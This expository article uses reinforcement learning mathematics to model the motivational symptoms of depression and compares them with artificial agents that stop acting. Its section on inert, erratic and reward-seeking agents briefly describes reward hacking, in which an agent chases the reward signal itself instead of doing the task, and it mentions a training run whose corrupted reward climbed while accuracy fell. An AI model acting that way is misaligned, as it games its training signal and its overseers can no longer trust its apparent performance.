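# Loss of motivation in reinforcement learning agents and what models of depression suggest about it

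## Reward, value and loss of motivation: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how people and animals choose, and researchers in computational psychiatry use it to describe what changes in depression. In these models, a person who has stopped acting may get less out of rewards, expect fewer of them, weigh effort more heavily against them, or believe that acting makes no difference. Artificial agents can change in similar ways because they also learn from rewards and estimates of future reward, both of which can weaken or break. The agent may then stop acting, act with little regard for results, or pursue the reward signal instead of the task.

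For an artificial agent, "motivation" means a pattern of choice, namely how readily the agent acts and how much it will do for a given reward. Using the word this way doesn't require assuming that the agent feels anything. Some animal researchers take the same position. In *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023) stay agnostic about which species consciously experience moods, and model what the animals do. For example, a rat that drinks less sugar water than it used to has changed its choices, whatever it feels. Neville and colleagues also give a reason to build models, which is that researchers have interpreted extra movement in an open arena both as a sign of more anxiety and as a sign of less.

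### The learning loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop between an agent and its environment. The agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. Its rule for choosing, usually a set of probabilities, is its policy. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent uses both to adjust its later choices.

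Suppose an agent faces two levers. The left lever pays one point on 20% of pulls and the right lever pays one point on 80%, but the agent does not know this. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, use two slot machines with these odds to show how such an agent learns. It keeps an estimate Q for each lever, starting at zero. After each pull it computes the prediction error, the gap between the reward it received and the reward it expected:

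δ = r − Q(a)

It then moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × δ

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, a win on the first pull of the right lever gives an error of 1 and raises the estimate from 0 to 0.1. A second win gives an error of 0.9 and raises the estimate to 0.19. A loss then gives an error of −0.19, and the estimate drops to 0.171. Over hundreds of pulls, the estimate comes to hover around 0.8. A win then produces an error of only 0.2 and a loss an error of −0.8, but wins are four times as common, so the errors cancel on average. Learning therefore settles when outcomes match expectations, even if the expected reward is low.

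Most tasks are longer than a single pull, and an action can pay off much later. The value of a state or an action is the total future reward that the agent expects from it. Agents usually discount distant rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away counts as 0.86. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason for estimating values at all: they turn delayed consequences into predictions that an agent can learn. The prediction error then takes in the future as well:

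δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value of the state the agent has left, and V(s′) is the value of the state it has reached. An error can now occur before any reward arrives. When a light that has always preceded a reward comes on, the agent's prospects improve, so the error is positive at that moment.

An agent that only stores values in this way is *model-free*. A *model-based* agent also learns what leads to what, and works out the value of an action by predicting its consequences. *Computational Psychiatry* (Adams, Huys and Roiser, 2015) illustrates the difference with a rat that has learned its way to salty food in a maze. Model-free learning leaves the rat with a sequence of turns that has led to the food, which is of little use if someone blocks the route or the rat becomes thirsty. A rat with a model of the maze can find another route, or decide not to seek salty food. The distinction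 matters for depression because a model-based system can represent a pessimistic belief about how the world works, rather than only a low value for a particular action.

### Choosing between actions

An agent that has estimated the value of each action must still decide whether to exploit what it knows, by taking the action that looks best, or explore, by trying an action whose outcome is uncertain. An agent that only exploits can get stuck on the worse action after a single reward. If its first pull of the left lever happens to give a reward, its estimate for that lever rises to 0.1, while its estimate for the untried right lever stays at zero. Later pulls without a reward shrink the left lever's estimate towards zero but never to zero, so the agent keeps pulling the worse lever forever.

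A common remedy is the softmax rule, which makes the probability of each action grow with its estimated value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

The choice precision, β, sets how reliably the agent picks the option it values most. Suppose the agent has learned the levers' correct values, 0.2 and 0.8. At β = 0 it ignores them and pulls each lever half the time. At β = 1 it pulls the better lever on about 65% of trials, and at β = 5 on about 95%. As β grows without limit, this share approaches 100%. A low β may reflect mistakes or attempts to learn more about the worse lever, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

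Policy entropy measures how spread out the choices are:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

With logarithms to base 2, the two-lever agent has an entropy of 1 bit at β = 0, about 0.28 bits at β = 5, and zero once it always pulls the same lever. Entropy can also be measured for language models, where each action is the choice of the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages the entropy of these choices over whole responses, and interprets low values as confidence and high values as uncertainty or exploration. An agent that always pulls the left lever has the same entropy as one that always pulls the right, so low entropy does not show that an agent's choices are correct.

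### Dopamine and prediction errors

Much of the interest in applying these equations to depression comes from evidence that brains compute something like a prediction error. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported recordings from macaque midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts that these neurons fired faster when the monkeys got juice unexpectedly. When a visual signal reliably came before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal and not to the juice. If the expected juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped. This pattern matches a prediction error, which would be positive for unexpected juice, zero for expected juice and negative for missing juice. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, report that 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons behaved this way.

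Recordings show only a correlation, but a later experiment tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. An animal that already knows that one cue predicts food normally learns nothing about a second cue presented alongside it, because the food is no surprise. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during this procedure, and the rats did learn about the second cue, so the artificial burst of dopamine activity had the same effect on learning as a surprise.

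The account now faces serious challenges. Some dopamine neurons show quite different patterns, some respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth, and dopamine contributes to learning even where there is no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the theory greatly or to abandon it. The models of choice do not depend on the outcome, because prediction errors are included in them for how well they account for what people and animals choose, whatever signal dopamine carries.

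### The motivational symptoms of depression

The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Depression* describes the disorder as a lasting low mood or loss of enjoyment or interest in activities. An episode lasts at least two weeks and is present most of the day, nearly every day. People with depression may also sleep badly, lose or gain appetite, tire easily, concentrate poorly, have low self-worth, feel hopeless about the future and think about dying. WHO estimates that 280 million people had depression in 2019. The reinforcement learning models address only part of the disorder, chiefly anhedonia, apathy and helplessness.

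Anhedonia is reduced interest in or pleasure from things that used to be rewarding. The definition covers two problems that can occur separately, enjoying a meal less and no longer bothering to seek one out. Apathy is a persistent loss of self-initiated action. According to *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, it also occurs in conditions such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease, and it differs from depression in that the person is emotionally neutral, without the sadness, guilt and hopelessness. The review *From movement to motivation* mentions a hypothesis that impaired processing of reward drives both anhedonia and apathy. It also notes that many of the tasks psychologists use cannot measure how well a person learns from rewards separately from how much the person values them. The two-lever equations treat these as different quantities, which is the main reason to fit such equations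 to patients' choices.

Helplessness is the belief that outcomes do not depend on what one does. The idea comes from experiments on *learned helplessness*, in which animals that had received unavoidable shocks later failed to escape avoidable ones. Adams and colleagues treat helplessness as a prior belief about whether good outcomes are achievable, meaning an expectation one brings into a new situation.

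Stolicyn, Romaniuk and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Link Between Motivational Factors and Cognitive Deficits in Depression*, reduce the motivational side of depression to three changes: a lower estimate of one's own control, lower sensitivity to reward, and a bias towards negative material. A modeller can express this bias as giving bad outcomes too much weight. They also review evidence that depression impairs working memory and attention, so poor performance on a laboratory task does not necessarily mean a patient cares less about the reward.

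Apathy, anhedonia and depressive symptoms overlap but are distinct. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationships between apathy, depression and anhedonia*, analysed questionnaires from 4,578 people. Among 1,419 healthy adults who were not taking antidepressants, 43% of those with anhedonia had neither apathy nor depressive symptoms, and 35% of those with depressive symptoms had neither of the other two. Only 15% of those with apathy had it alone. In a small group of 37 hospital patients with major depression, only one had depressive symptoms alone. The percentages depend on the cut-off scores that Zhao and colleagues used instead of clinical diagnoses, but the symptoms also separated when they analysed the individual questions. A model that reproduces apathy has therefore not reproduced depression, and an agent that stops acting resembles a depressed person in at most one respect.

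### How a value signal can degrade

An agent's value signal is everything that carries information about how good its actions are: the reward, the learned values, and the errors the agent computes from them. This signal can degrade in at least six ways, and the two levers show how they differ.

| Degradation | Effect on the two-lever agent |
|---|---|
| Weakened | Each payout counts for half a point. The estimates settle near 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. |
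| Noisy | Random amounts raise or lower every reward. The estimates swing from pull to pull. |
| Absent | Every pull returns zero. The estimates stay at zero or sink towards it. |
| Independent of action | Half of all pulls pay, whichever lever the agent chooses. Both estimates settle near 0.5. |
| Shifted towards punishment | Every outcome is one point worse, so a win brings 0 and a loss −1. The estimates settle near −0.8 and −0.2. |
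| Corrupted | A faulty counter credits the left lever with the right lever's payouts. The agent learns to prefer the worse lever. |

Several of these occur in the training of language models. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, devotes a chapter to one kind of absent reward, a reward that stays at zero from the start. It also reports a run with a corrupted reward, which climbed for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell. This reward was strong and responded to what the model did, but it no longer tracked the task. Researchers can also deliberately make a reward independent of action. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) describes an experiment with two copies of one model. One copy earns rewards, and the other, the yoked control, receives the same rewards but cannot influence them.

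Loss of motivation can originate in the environment or in the agent. Models of depression usually place the cause in the person. The available rewards are unchanged, but the person's reward sensitivity, the strength with which a given reward affects choice, has fallen. In Verma's examples, the cause is the reward that the training program gives. These two causes can have the same effect on learning, since halving every reward and halving the agent's response to every reward lead to the same estimates. This equivalence is the best argument for applying ideas from psychiatry to machines. Controllability, the degree to which outcomes depend on the agent's own actions, needs more care because the agent's belief about it can be wrong. An agent that spent a long time with levers that did nothing may continue to treat them as useless after someone repairs them.

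### Inert, erratic and reward-seeking agents

Suppose the agent can also leave both levers alone, which earns and loses nothing, and that each pull carries an effort penalty of 0.1 points. With an intact signal, the right lever is worth 0.7 points a pull after effort. An agent that rests anyway is *inert*, meaning that it chooses inaction, or the action that takes the least effort, although a better option is available. If the penalty were 0.9 points, resting would be the best choice and the agent would not be inert. An inert agent may still be choosing correctly by its own estimates. If it has come to expect nothing from either lever, it estimates that a pull would lose 0.1 points and that resting is better. An observer therefore needs to know the levers' actual rewards to tell that the agent is inert.

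An *erratic* agent's choices depend little on what the options are worth. Wilson and Collins recommend including a model of this pattern when fitting models to human choices, because some participants press buttons at random instead of doing the task. An exploring agent can look much the same for a while, but its later choices should change as it sees the results, whereas an erratic agent keeps pulling a lever even after a thousand trials have shown it to be worse than the other.

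A *reward-seeking* agent acts to obtain the reward signal itself rather than to do the task that the signal was meant to measure. If a loose wire adds a point to the counter whenever the agent touches it, a reward-seeking agent might leave the levers and keep touching the wire. It works hard and consistently, but for the wrong thing, and none of the motivational symptoms of depression resembles this. It is also the hardest of the three to recognise, because it pulls the same lever as an agent that does the job until it can get points without doing the work.

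## How models of depression explain low reward sensitivity, effort and pessimism

A person may stop acting because of a change in any of several parts of the learning loop. Computational psychiatrists have modeled four of them: how much a reward counts, how much effort it takes to act, how strongly good and bad surprises change expectations, and how mood alters the perceived value of later rewards. These models are theories of how motivation could fail, and more than one could apply to the same patient. Their predictions differ for the two levers, one of which gives one point on 20% of pulls and the other on 80%.

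### Reward sensitivity

The simplest account of anhedonia is that a reward shrinks before it affects learning. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, express this by adding one number, ρ, to the prediction error:

δ = ρ × r − Q(a)

The reward sensitivity ρ scales how much each reward is worth to the learner. Setting ρ to 0.5 has the same effect as halving every payout, so the gap between the two levers' estimates shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3. With a choice precision of β = 5, the learner then pulls the better lever on about 82% of trials instead of 95%. ρ measures only how strongly past rewards influence choice, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the learner feels less pleasure.

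A lower learning rate α has a different effect, because α multiplies the whole prediction error and not just the reward. The learner reaches the same estimate, but more slowly. The table gives the average estimate for the right lever, starting from zero.

| Learner | After 10 pulls | After 100 pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (ρ = 1, α = 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Slow to learn (ρ = 1, α = 0.05) | 0.32 | 0.80 |
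| Insensitive to reward (ρ = 0.5, α = 0.1) | 0.26 | 0.40 |

After ten pulls, the slow learner (low α) and the insensitive learner (low ρ) behave much alike, and only a longer run separates them. Huys and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner on a reward task, and both roughly reproduced the same weak preference for the more rewarded response. When they fitted the model to people's choices, the estimates of α and ρ had a correlation of −0.41, partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. The difference matters for biology because, if bursts of dopamine carry the prediction error, weakening them should act like a lower α. A low ρ would have to arise earlier, before the brain computes the error.

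Lower choice precision is even harder to distinguish from low reward sensitivity. Suppose one learner has ρ = 0.5 and β = 5, and another has ρ = 1 and β = 2.5. If both start from zero and receive the same outcomes, the first learner's estimates are always half the second's. The softmax rule multiplies them by a β that is twice as large, so both learners make every choice with the same probability. β and ρ affect behaviour only through their product, so no amount of data from such a task can separate them. Huys and colleagues point out that insensitivity to reward could therefore be mistaken for too much exploration.

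Low ρ and low β have different effects when something in the choice does not shrink along with the reward. If the effort of each pull again subtracts 0.1 points and resting is worth nothing, the right lever is worth 0.8ρ − 0.1. This is negative when ρ is below 0.125, so the learner estimates that resting is better. A learner with ρ = 1 and a very low β still values the right lever at 0.7, but it chooses almost evenly among the two levers and resting. An experiment that includes effort can therefore distinguish a learner who finds the reward too small from one who chooses haphazardly.

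### Effort and the price of delay

An effort cost determines whether an action is worth taking, but animals also decide how fast to act. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, built a model in which a simulated rat chooses an action together with a latency τ, the time it will take to complete it. Acting quickly costs energy. Acting slowly also has a cost, because the rat could have spent the time earning rewards. If R̄ is the average reward per second after costs, an action that lasts τ seconds forgoes R̄τ. The value of taking action a with latency τ is then:

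Q(a, τ) = expected reward − c − k/τ − R̄τ + value of the next state

Here c is a fixed effort cost and k/τ is the cost of speed, which doubles when the rat halves the time. In tasks where the outcome does not depend on the delay, the best latency balances the cost of speed against the cost of time:

τ* = √(k/R̄)

If the average reward falls to a quarter of its former level, the best latency doubles. Neither c nor the reward for the action appears in this formula, so a low average reward slows everything the animal does. The same reasoning explains why hungry rats are quicker even at things like grooming, which brings them no food. Food is worth more to a hungry rat, so it loses more value with each second it spends away from the lever.

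Low reward sensitivity causes slowness in the same way, because smaller subjective rewards have a smaller average. If an agent can only pull the right lever or rest, with c = 0.1 and, for illustration, k = 0.35, its best speed depends on ρ as follows.

| Reward sensitivity ρ | Worth of a pull, before the cost of speed | Best time per pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.3 seconds |
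| 0.25 | 0.1 | 7.0 seconds |
| 0.125 | 0 | never |

In this model, the agent slows down more and more before it stops, so slowness and inaction are degrees of the same change. Niv and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how willing an animal is to make an effort rather than whether it is willing.

They propose that the background level of dopamine, rather than its brief bursts, signals the average reward (R̄). To simulate a loss of dopamine, they cut R̄ by 60%, which lengthens the best latency by 58%. Counting lever presses can hide this slowing. When every press earned a pellet, the total number of presses changed little because the simulated rats spent most of the session eating. The total fell much more when a pellet took 16 presses. The slower rats also switched between actions less often, because the fixed cost of switching had become large compared with the reduced cost of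 speed. An animal with this deficit might therefore repeat one action for reasons other than preference.

A maze experiment shows how the background level of dopamine and the bursts might have separate effects. One arm of the maze holds four food pellets behind a barrier, and the other holds a single pellet with no barrier. Hungry rats usually climb for the four pellets, but they prefer the single pellet after researchers deplete dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. Niv and colleagues suggest that weaker bursts make four pellets count as, say, two, and one pellet as half. The advantage of climbing then shrinks from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may no longer be worth the effort. The rat needs a few trials to learn these lower values. A lower background level should act immediately, so on its first trial after the depletion the rat should still climb, but more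 slowly.

Drug studies in healthy people give the dopamine part of the theory mixed support. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* reviews an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when the average reward was higher. The link was stronger in those who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), which used two effort tasks, reports in its title that the drug effect did not depend on the value of time. This is evidence against dopamine carrying the R̄ signal, but slowing down when the average reward is low would still make sense if something else carried it.

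Slowness also has more than one possible cause, since doubling k has the same effect on the best latency as halving R̄. *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* covers both possibilities in patients who move slowly. They may underestimate what their time is worth, or movement may seem to them to take more effort.

### Unequal learning from good and bad surprises

The models so far reduce what an agent gets from acting. Another group of models leaves rewards and costs alone and changes how the agent learns from surprises. It has one learning rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones:

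V ← V + α⁺ × δ if δ > 0

V ← V + α⁻ × δ if δ < 0

Suppose that α⁺ is 0.1 and α⁻ is 0.2, and that the agent starts with the correct value for the right lever, 0.8. Out of five pulls, four typically win and one loses. Each win has an error of 0.2 and raises the value by about 0.02, or 0.08 in total. The loss has an error of −0.8 and lowers it by 0.16, so the value sinks. It settles at about 0.67, where four wins and one loss cancel out. At α⁻ = 0.4 it settles at 0.5. In general, for a lever that pays one point with probability p:

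V = p × α⁺ / (p × α⁺ + (1 − p) × α⁻)

An agent's pessimism depends only on the ratio of the two learning rates, α⁺ and α⁻. Halving α⁺ makes an agent as pessimistic as doubling α⁻ does, although the agent with the halved α⁺ learns more slowly.

The bias from unequal learning depends on uncertainty, so it predicts an aversion to risk, which a lower reward sensitivity ρ does not predict on its own. If a third lever always gives 0.7 points, an unbiased agent still prefers the right lever, which it values at 0.8. An agent with ρ = 0.5 has the same preference, since it values the two levers at 0.35 and 0.4. The agent with α⁻ twice α⁺ correctly values the certain lever at 0.7 but undervalues the right one at 0.67, so it usually chooses the certain lever.

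Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, propose a biological cause for this kind of pessimism. They start from rodents under chronic mild stress, a common animal model of depression. Grace and colleagues found that this stress leaves fewer dopamine neurons active in the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain, while those that stay active fire much as before. Many studies of depression have found that people learn less from good outcomes and about as much as usual from bad ones. Losing dopamine neurons at random would not produce this pessimism, because the neurons respond to both good and bad surprises, so both signals should weaken.

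Botvinick and colleagues resolve the conflict with an idea from artificial intelligence. In *distributional reinforcement learning*, an agent learns many values for the same state, each with its own α⁺ and α⁻. Some are optimistic and some pessimistic, and together they represent the whole range of rewards that might follow. For example, if a gamble pays one point or nothing with equal odds, five values whose α⁺ makes up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the sum of their two rates settle at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5, the true mean. If the two most optimistic values stop contributing, the average falls to 0.3, although the gamble and the remaining values have not changed.

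Dabney and colleagues reported in 2020 that dopamine neurons vary in much this way, with some responding more steeply to good surprises and others to bad ones. The 2025 theory is that depression mainly silences the first group, the optimistic neurons. In simulations, Botvinick and colleagues removed the optimistic units from a model and gave it an even chance of winning or losing a dollar. The altered model learned a lower value for this gamble than the intact model did, and its prediction errors were weaker, especially after wins. In other tasks it learned faster from losses than from gains, and it came to prefer a guaranteed 50 cents to an even chance of a dollar or nothing.

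The simulations show that losing optimistic neurons would be enough to produce these effects, but not that depression involves such a loss. Botvinick and colleagues call that claim the most speculative part of the theory. Recording dopamine neurons in stressed rodents would test it directly. If the theory is right, the neurons with the steepest responses to good surprises should be scarce. The theory also assumes that dopamine signals prediction errors, which is disputed. It does not directly explain why depressed people are pessimistic about specific future events, and it explains reduced effort only indirectly, by suggesting that people may try less because they expect less in return.

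### Mood and later rewards

All of these parameters can stay fixed for a lifetime, but moods come and go. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, treat mood as a running average of recent prediction errors, which in turn changes how large the next reward seems. Their model has five steps:

perceived r = r × fᵐ

δ = perceived r − v

h ← h + η × (δ − h)

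m = tanh(h)

v ← v + α × δ

Here v is the expected reward and h is the running average of errors, which changes at a rate η. The tanh function converts h into a mood m between −1 and 1. The parameter f sets how strongly mood changes the perceived size of rewards. With f = 1, mood has no effect. With f = 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 10.95 in a moderately good mood (m = 0.5) and like 9.13 in an equally bad one. The factor fᵐ therefore scales rewards as ρ does, except that it rises and falls with recent events. A person measured only during a period of low mood could appear to have permanently low reward sensitivity.

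Eldar and Niv tested the idea on 56 volunteers who learned to choose between slot machines before and after a draw that won or lost them $7. People whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods later preferred the machines they had played after winning or before losing, even though all the machines paid equally often. People with stable moods showed no such bias. A different relationship between money and its subjective value might also explain the effect of winning, but Eldar and Niv consider this unlikely because it would have to apply only to people with unstable moods.

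The model can produce mood swings even when rewards stay the same. Eldar and Niv simulated an agent that at first expected nothing and then received 500 rewards of 10. With f = 1, it learned to expect 10 and its mood returned to neutral. With f = 1.2, its mood and expectations rose and fell throughout. The early rewards were pleasant surprises, which improved its mood and made later rewards seem larger than 10. Once the agent had come to expect these larger rewards, the surprises stopped and its good mood faded, so a reward of 10 was a disappointment. Its mood then turned bad and rewards seemed smaller than they were, until its expectations had fallen so low that 10 was a pleasant surprise again.

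An analysis of the equations gives the point beyond which swings are certain to persist after an initial surprise:

f > exp((1 + α/η) / r)

With r = 10 and equal rates, the threshold is about 1.22, slightly above the value at which the simulated agent was already swinging. Swings start more easily when mood changes quickly and expectations change slowly, and when rewards are large. For a reward of 1 the threshold is about 7.4, so a bias that is harmless in one task could cause swings in another, or even in the same task if rewards are counted in different units. The volunteers did not go through full cycles, which typically take months in real life, so the experiment supports the existence of the bias but not the predicted swings.

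Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, argue that letting mood bias how rewards are perceived speeds up learning when rewards change together. If rain makes fruit more plentiful on every tree, an animal that finds more than it expected on the first few trees should raise its expectations for the others. A good mood has roughly this effect, because it makes each new fruit seem more rewarding. It also helps expectations catch up sooner when rewards are rising, as in spring. On this view, mood disorders occur when this useful mechanism reacts too strongly or for too long.

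The mood model and the pessimism account conflict over which kind of unequal learning should cause low mood. The agent that expects 0.67 from a lever worth 0.8 gets an average of 0.13 points more per pull than it expects. If mood follows prediction errors, this pessimist should be in a good mood. Eldar and colleagues accept this and suggest that low mood can come from learning too little from bad surprises. With α⁺ = 0.2 and α⁻ = 0.1, the agent expects 0.89 from the same lever and gets an average of 0.09 points less per pull than it expects, for as long as it keeps playing. They add that most people report good moods and avoid risks, which fits a larger α⁻ in the general population. Botvinick and colleagues instead cite evidence that high expectations themselves improve mood, so that low values directly produce low mood. Measuring expectations, surprises and mood together could help decide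 between these explanations, because a pessimistic learner and an over-optimistic one would differ in both their expectations and their average surprise.

### Why anhedonia arises

*A Computational View on the Nature of Reward and Value in Anhedonia* (Huys and Browning, 2021) argues that most computational accounts of anhedonia can fit a person's choices without explaining how they came to choose that way. This criticism applies most clearly to reward sensitivity, because a low ρ is a precise description of how little rewards affect a person, without any account of what lowered it. Unequal learning rates also need a cause. The vigour model does better because it derives slowness from a low average reward, but it doesn't explain why the average is low. Botvinick and colleagues name a physical cause, although they cannot yet explain why stress would silence optimistic neurons in particular.

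Huys and Browning examine two mechanisms that might produce anhedonia. In the first, a reward is something that reduces a need, and a person has several needs at once, so an action that serves one need can work against another. For example, going out for a meal relieves hunger but may be worth little to someone who badly needs rest, even if their response to food is normal.

The second mechanism involves the model of the world that a person uses to judge the value of events. Beliefs about what an event is associated with can reduce the value of an otherwise rewarding event. Praise might mean little to someone who expects it to lead only to harder demands, and more praise would not help while that belief lasted. Similarly, believing that one's actions have little influence on what happens could lower the value of acting.

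## How beliefs about control govern exploration and giving up

An agent can stop acting simply because it believes its actions make little difference, even when it values rewards fully, acting takes little effort and its expectations are unbiased. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* argues that an uncontrollable environment is not worth exploring because an agent cannot reliably exploit what it finds there. A model of this belief needs a definition of control, which reinforcement learning does not provide.

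### Why control is hard to define

A reinforcement learning problem specifies states, actions, rewards and the probabilities that link them. It has no term for control, and an action's value does not measure it. If a lever gives one point on half of all pulls, pulling it has a value of 0.5 whether the other lever gives nothing or gives a point just as often, even though the choice of lever affects the expected reward only in the first case.

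Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, point out that predictable outcomes alone do not give an agent control. They first consider the idea that an agent has more control when its actions' outcomes have low entropy, meaning that repeating an action produces the same outcome. If every action leads to the same outcome, however, the agent can predict what will happen but cannot change it. An agent that can bring about every outcome except the one it cares about also has little control, however reliable its actions are.

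The Champalimaud Foundation (2022) describes an experiment that separates prediction from control. Players explore virtual houses by choosing between two doors. In an uncontrollable house, the sequence of rooms is fixed, so either door in the kitchen leads to the bathroom. A player who has learned the sequence can predict the next room but cannot change it.

*From helplessness to controllability* handles this case by comparing the probability of an outcome if the animal takes an action with its probability if the animal does not. The animal has control if the two probabilities differ for some action. Suppose a shock stops within ten seconds on half the occasions when a rat turns a wheel, and on half the occasions when it does not. Relief often follows turning the wheel, but the wheel gives the rat no control because relief is just as likely without turning it.

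People also differ in what they count as control. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, distinguish three quantities, of which each existing measure of control captures only one: the number of different actions available, the number of outcomes an agent can certainly reach, and the number it could possibly reach. They asked 71 people which of two virtual rooms they would rather be in to collect a gold coin that would appear at a random spot. A weighted combination of the last two numbers best explained the choices of 50 people. About two-thirds of the 50 gave more weight to the outcomes they could possibly reach, and the rest to those they could certainly reach. Two people who both report little control may therefore lack different kinds of it.

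### A belief about how variable outcomes are

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan nevertheless build their model on the variability of outcomes, because it keeps the mathematics simple. Their agent chooses between slot machines whose payouts it does not know. Before it tries a machine, it has a prior belief about how much that machine's payouts will vary from pull to pull. After N pulls, of which N(r) paid the amount r, it predicts the next payout as follows:

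P(r) = α/(α + N) × B(r) + N(r)/(α + N)

Here α is a concentration parameter, not the learning rate of the earlier equations, and B(r) gives every possible payout the same probability. α acts as a number of imaginary earlier pulls that paid each amount equally often. When α is close to 0, the agent expects a machine to repeat its first payout forever. When α is very large, it learns almost nothing about the next payout from past ones. The control parameter is −log α, so a higher value means the agent believes it has more control.

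The agent also plans ahead. It values a pull by the payout it expects plus the value of the best choice it could make after seeing that payout:

Q(a) = Σ P(r) × [r + value of the best next choice after seeing r]

Suppose machines can pay from 1 to 5 points. The agent has pulled one machine five times, and it paid 2 twice and 4 three times, an average of 3.2. A new machine has an expected payout of 3, whatever α is. With one pull left, the known machine is always the better choice, but with two left, the better choice depends on α.

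When α is close to 0 and the agent tries the new machine first, it expects 3 points, and that pull shows what the machine will give next time. After a 1, 2 or 3, the agent goes back to the known machine, which is worth 3.2, and after a 4 or 5 it stays. The second pull is therefore worth (3.2 + 3.2 + 3.2 + 4 + 5)/5 = 3.72, for a total of 6.72. If the agent starts with the known machine, it expects 3.2 points. A 2, which has a probability of 0.4, lowers that machine's average to 3, and a 4 raises it to 3.33. The second pull is then worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3.33 = 3.2, for a total of 6.40, so the agent explores by trying the new machine first.

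At α = 1, the known machine's expected payout is (3 + 16)/6 = 3.17, because one imaginary pull worth 3 is added to five real pulls that paid 16 in total. If the new machine pays r on its first pull, its expected payout becomes (3 + r)/2, so a payout of 5 raises it to 4. At α = 10, the known machine's expected payout is 3.07 and the new machine's becomes (30 + r)/11, so a payout of 5 raises it to only 3.18.

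| α | Control parameter | Second pull, after trying the new machine | Total, new machine first | Total, known machine first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Very high | 3.72 | 6.72 | 6.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.40 | 6.40 | 6.34 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 3.09 | 6.09 | 6.14 |

The two totals are equal at an α of about 1.83, and above that the agent stops exploring. At α = 10, the agent still expects 3 points from an untried machine, but it doesn't try one because it would learn too little from a good payout for exploring to be worthwhile. This differs from the pessimism caused by unequal learning rates, which lowers the expected payout itself.

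Low reward sensitivity does not have this effect either. If every reward counts half as much, the totals for an agent with α close to 0 are 3.36 and 3.20, and it still prefers to explore. In practice, low reward sensitivity is harder to separate from beliefs about control. When Huys and colleagues simulated fitting the model to choices, the estimates of control and reward sensitivity were correlated, so they gave participants a second task that measured reward sensitivity alone. Participants who reported more hopelessness chose as if payouts were more variable.

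A belief in low control also makes thinking ahead less worthwhile. An agent that looks only one pull ahead always starts with the known machine. Planning for both pulls instead gains 0.32 points when α is close to 0, 0.06 points at α = 1 and nothing at α = 10. Lieder, Goodman and Huys (2013), in *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which mental effort is worth more when an agent believes it has more control. A person who feels helpless might therefore think less about decisions as well as try fewer things.

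The slot-machine model has the same weakness as the definition it uses, because a machine that always pays 1 counts as fully controllable. *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (Huys and Dayan, 2009) develops the approach by treating other components of control as prior beliefs too, including the fraction of the available reward that an agent can reliably obtain by acting. On this measure, reliable access to worthless outcomes gives no control. *The resource elasticity of control* (Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar, 2025) uses the same definition and adds that the fraction can depend on how much effort, time or money the agent invests.

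### How giving up preserves the belief

If the new slot machine pays 5 every time, the agent at α = 10 does not find out, because it spends both pulls on the known machine. Its belief that payouts are highly variable keeps it from collecting the evidence that would most clearly contradict that belief.

In this game, an agent may be able to escape the trap because the known machine also provides evidence about α. By the formula above, a record of two 2s and three 4s is about 1.8 times as likely at α = 1 as at α = 10, so an agent that could revise its α would slowly learn that payouts vary less than it thought. Resting offers no such evidence if its result doesn't depend on whether acting would have worked.

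Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) studied choices of this kind in *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*. Participants imagined meeting a robber while walking home with their tips. They could hand over the money or pay a cost to fight, and they kept the tips if they won. Each robber appeared on four to eight trials in a row and had a fixed chance of losing, which participants did not know. In the model that best described their choices, a person begins with a certain number of imaginary wins and losses. Each real win or loss adds one to the matching count, and handing over the money changes neither.

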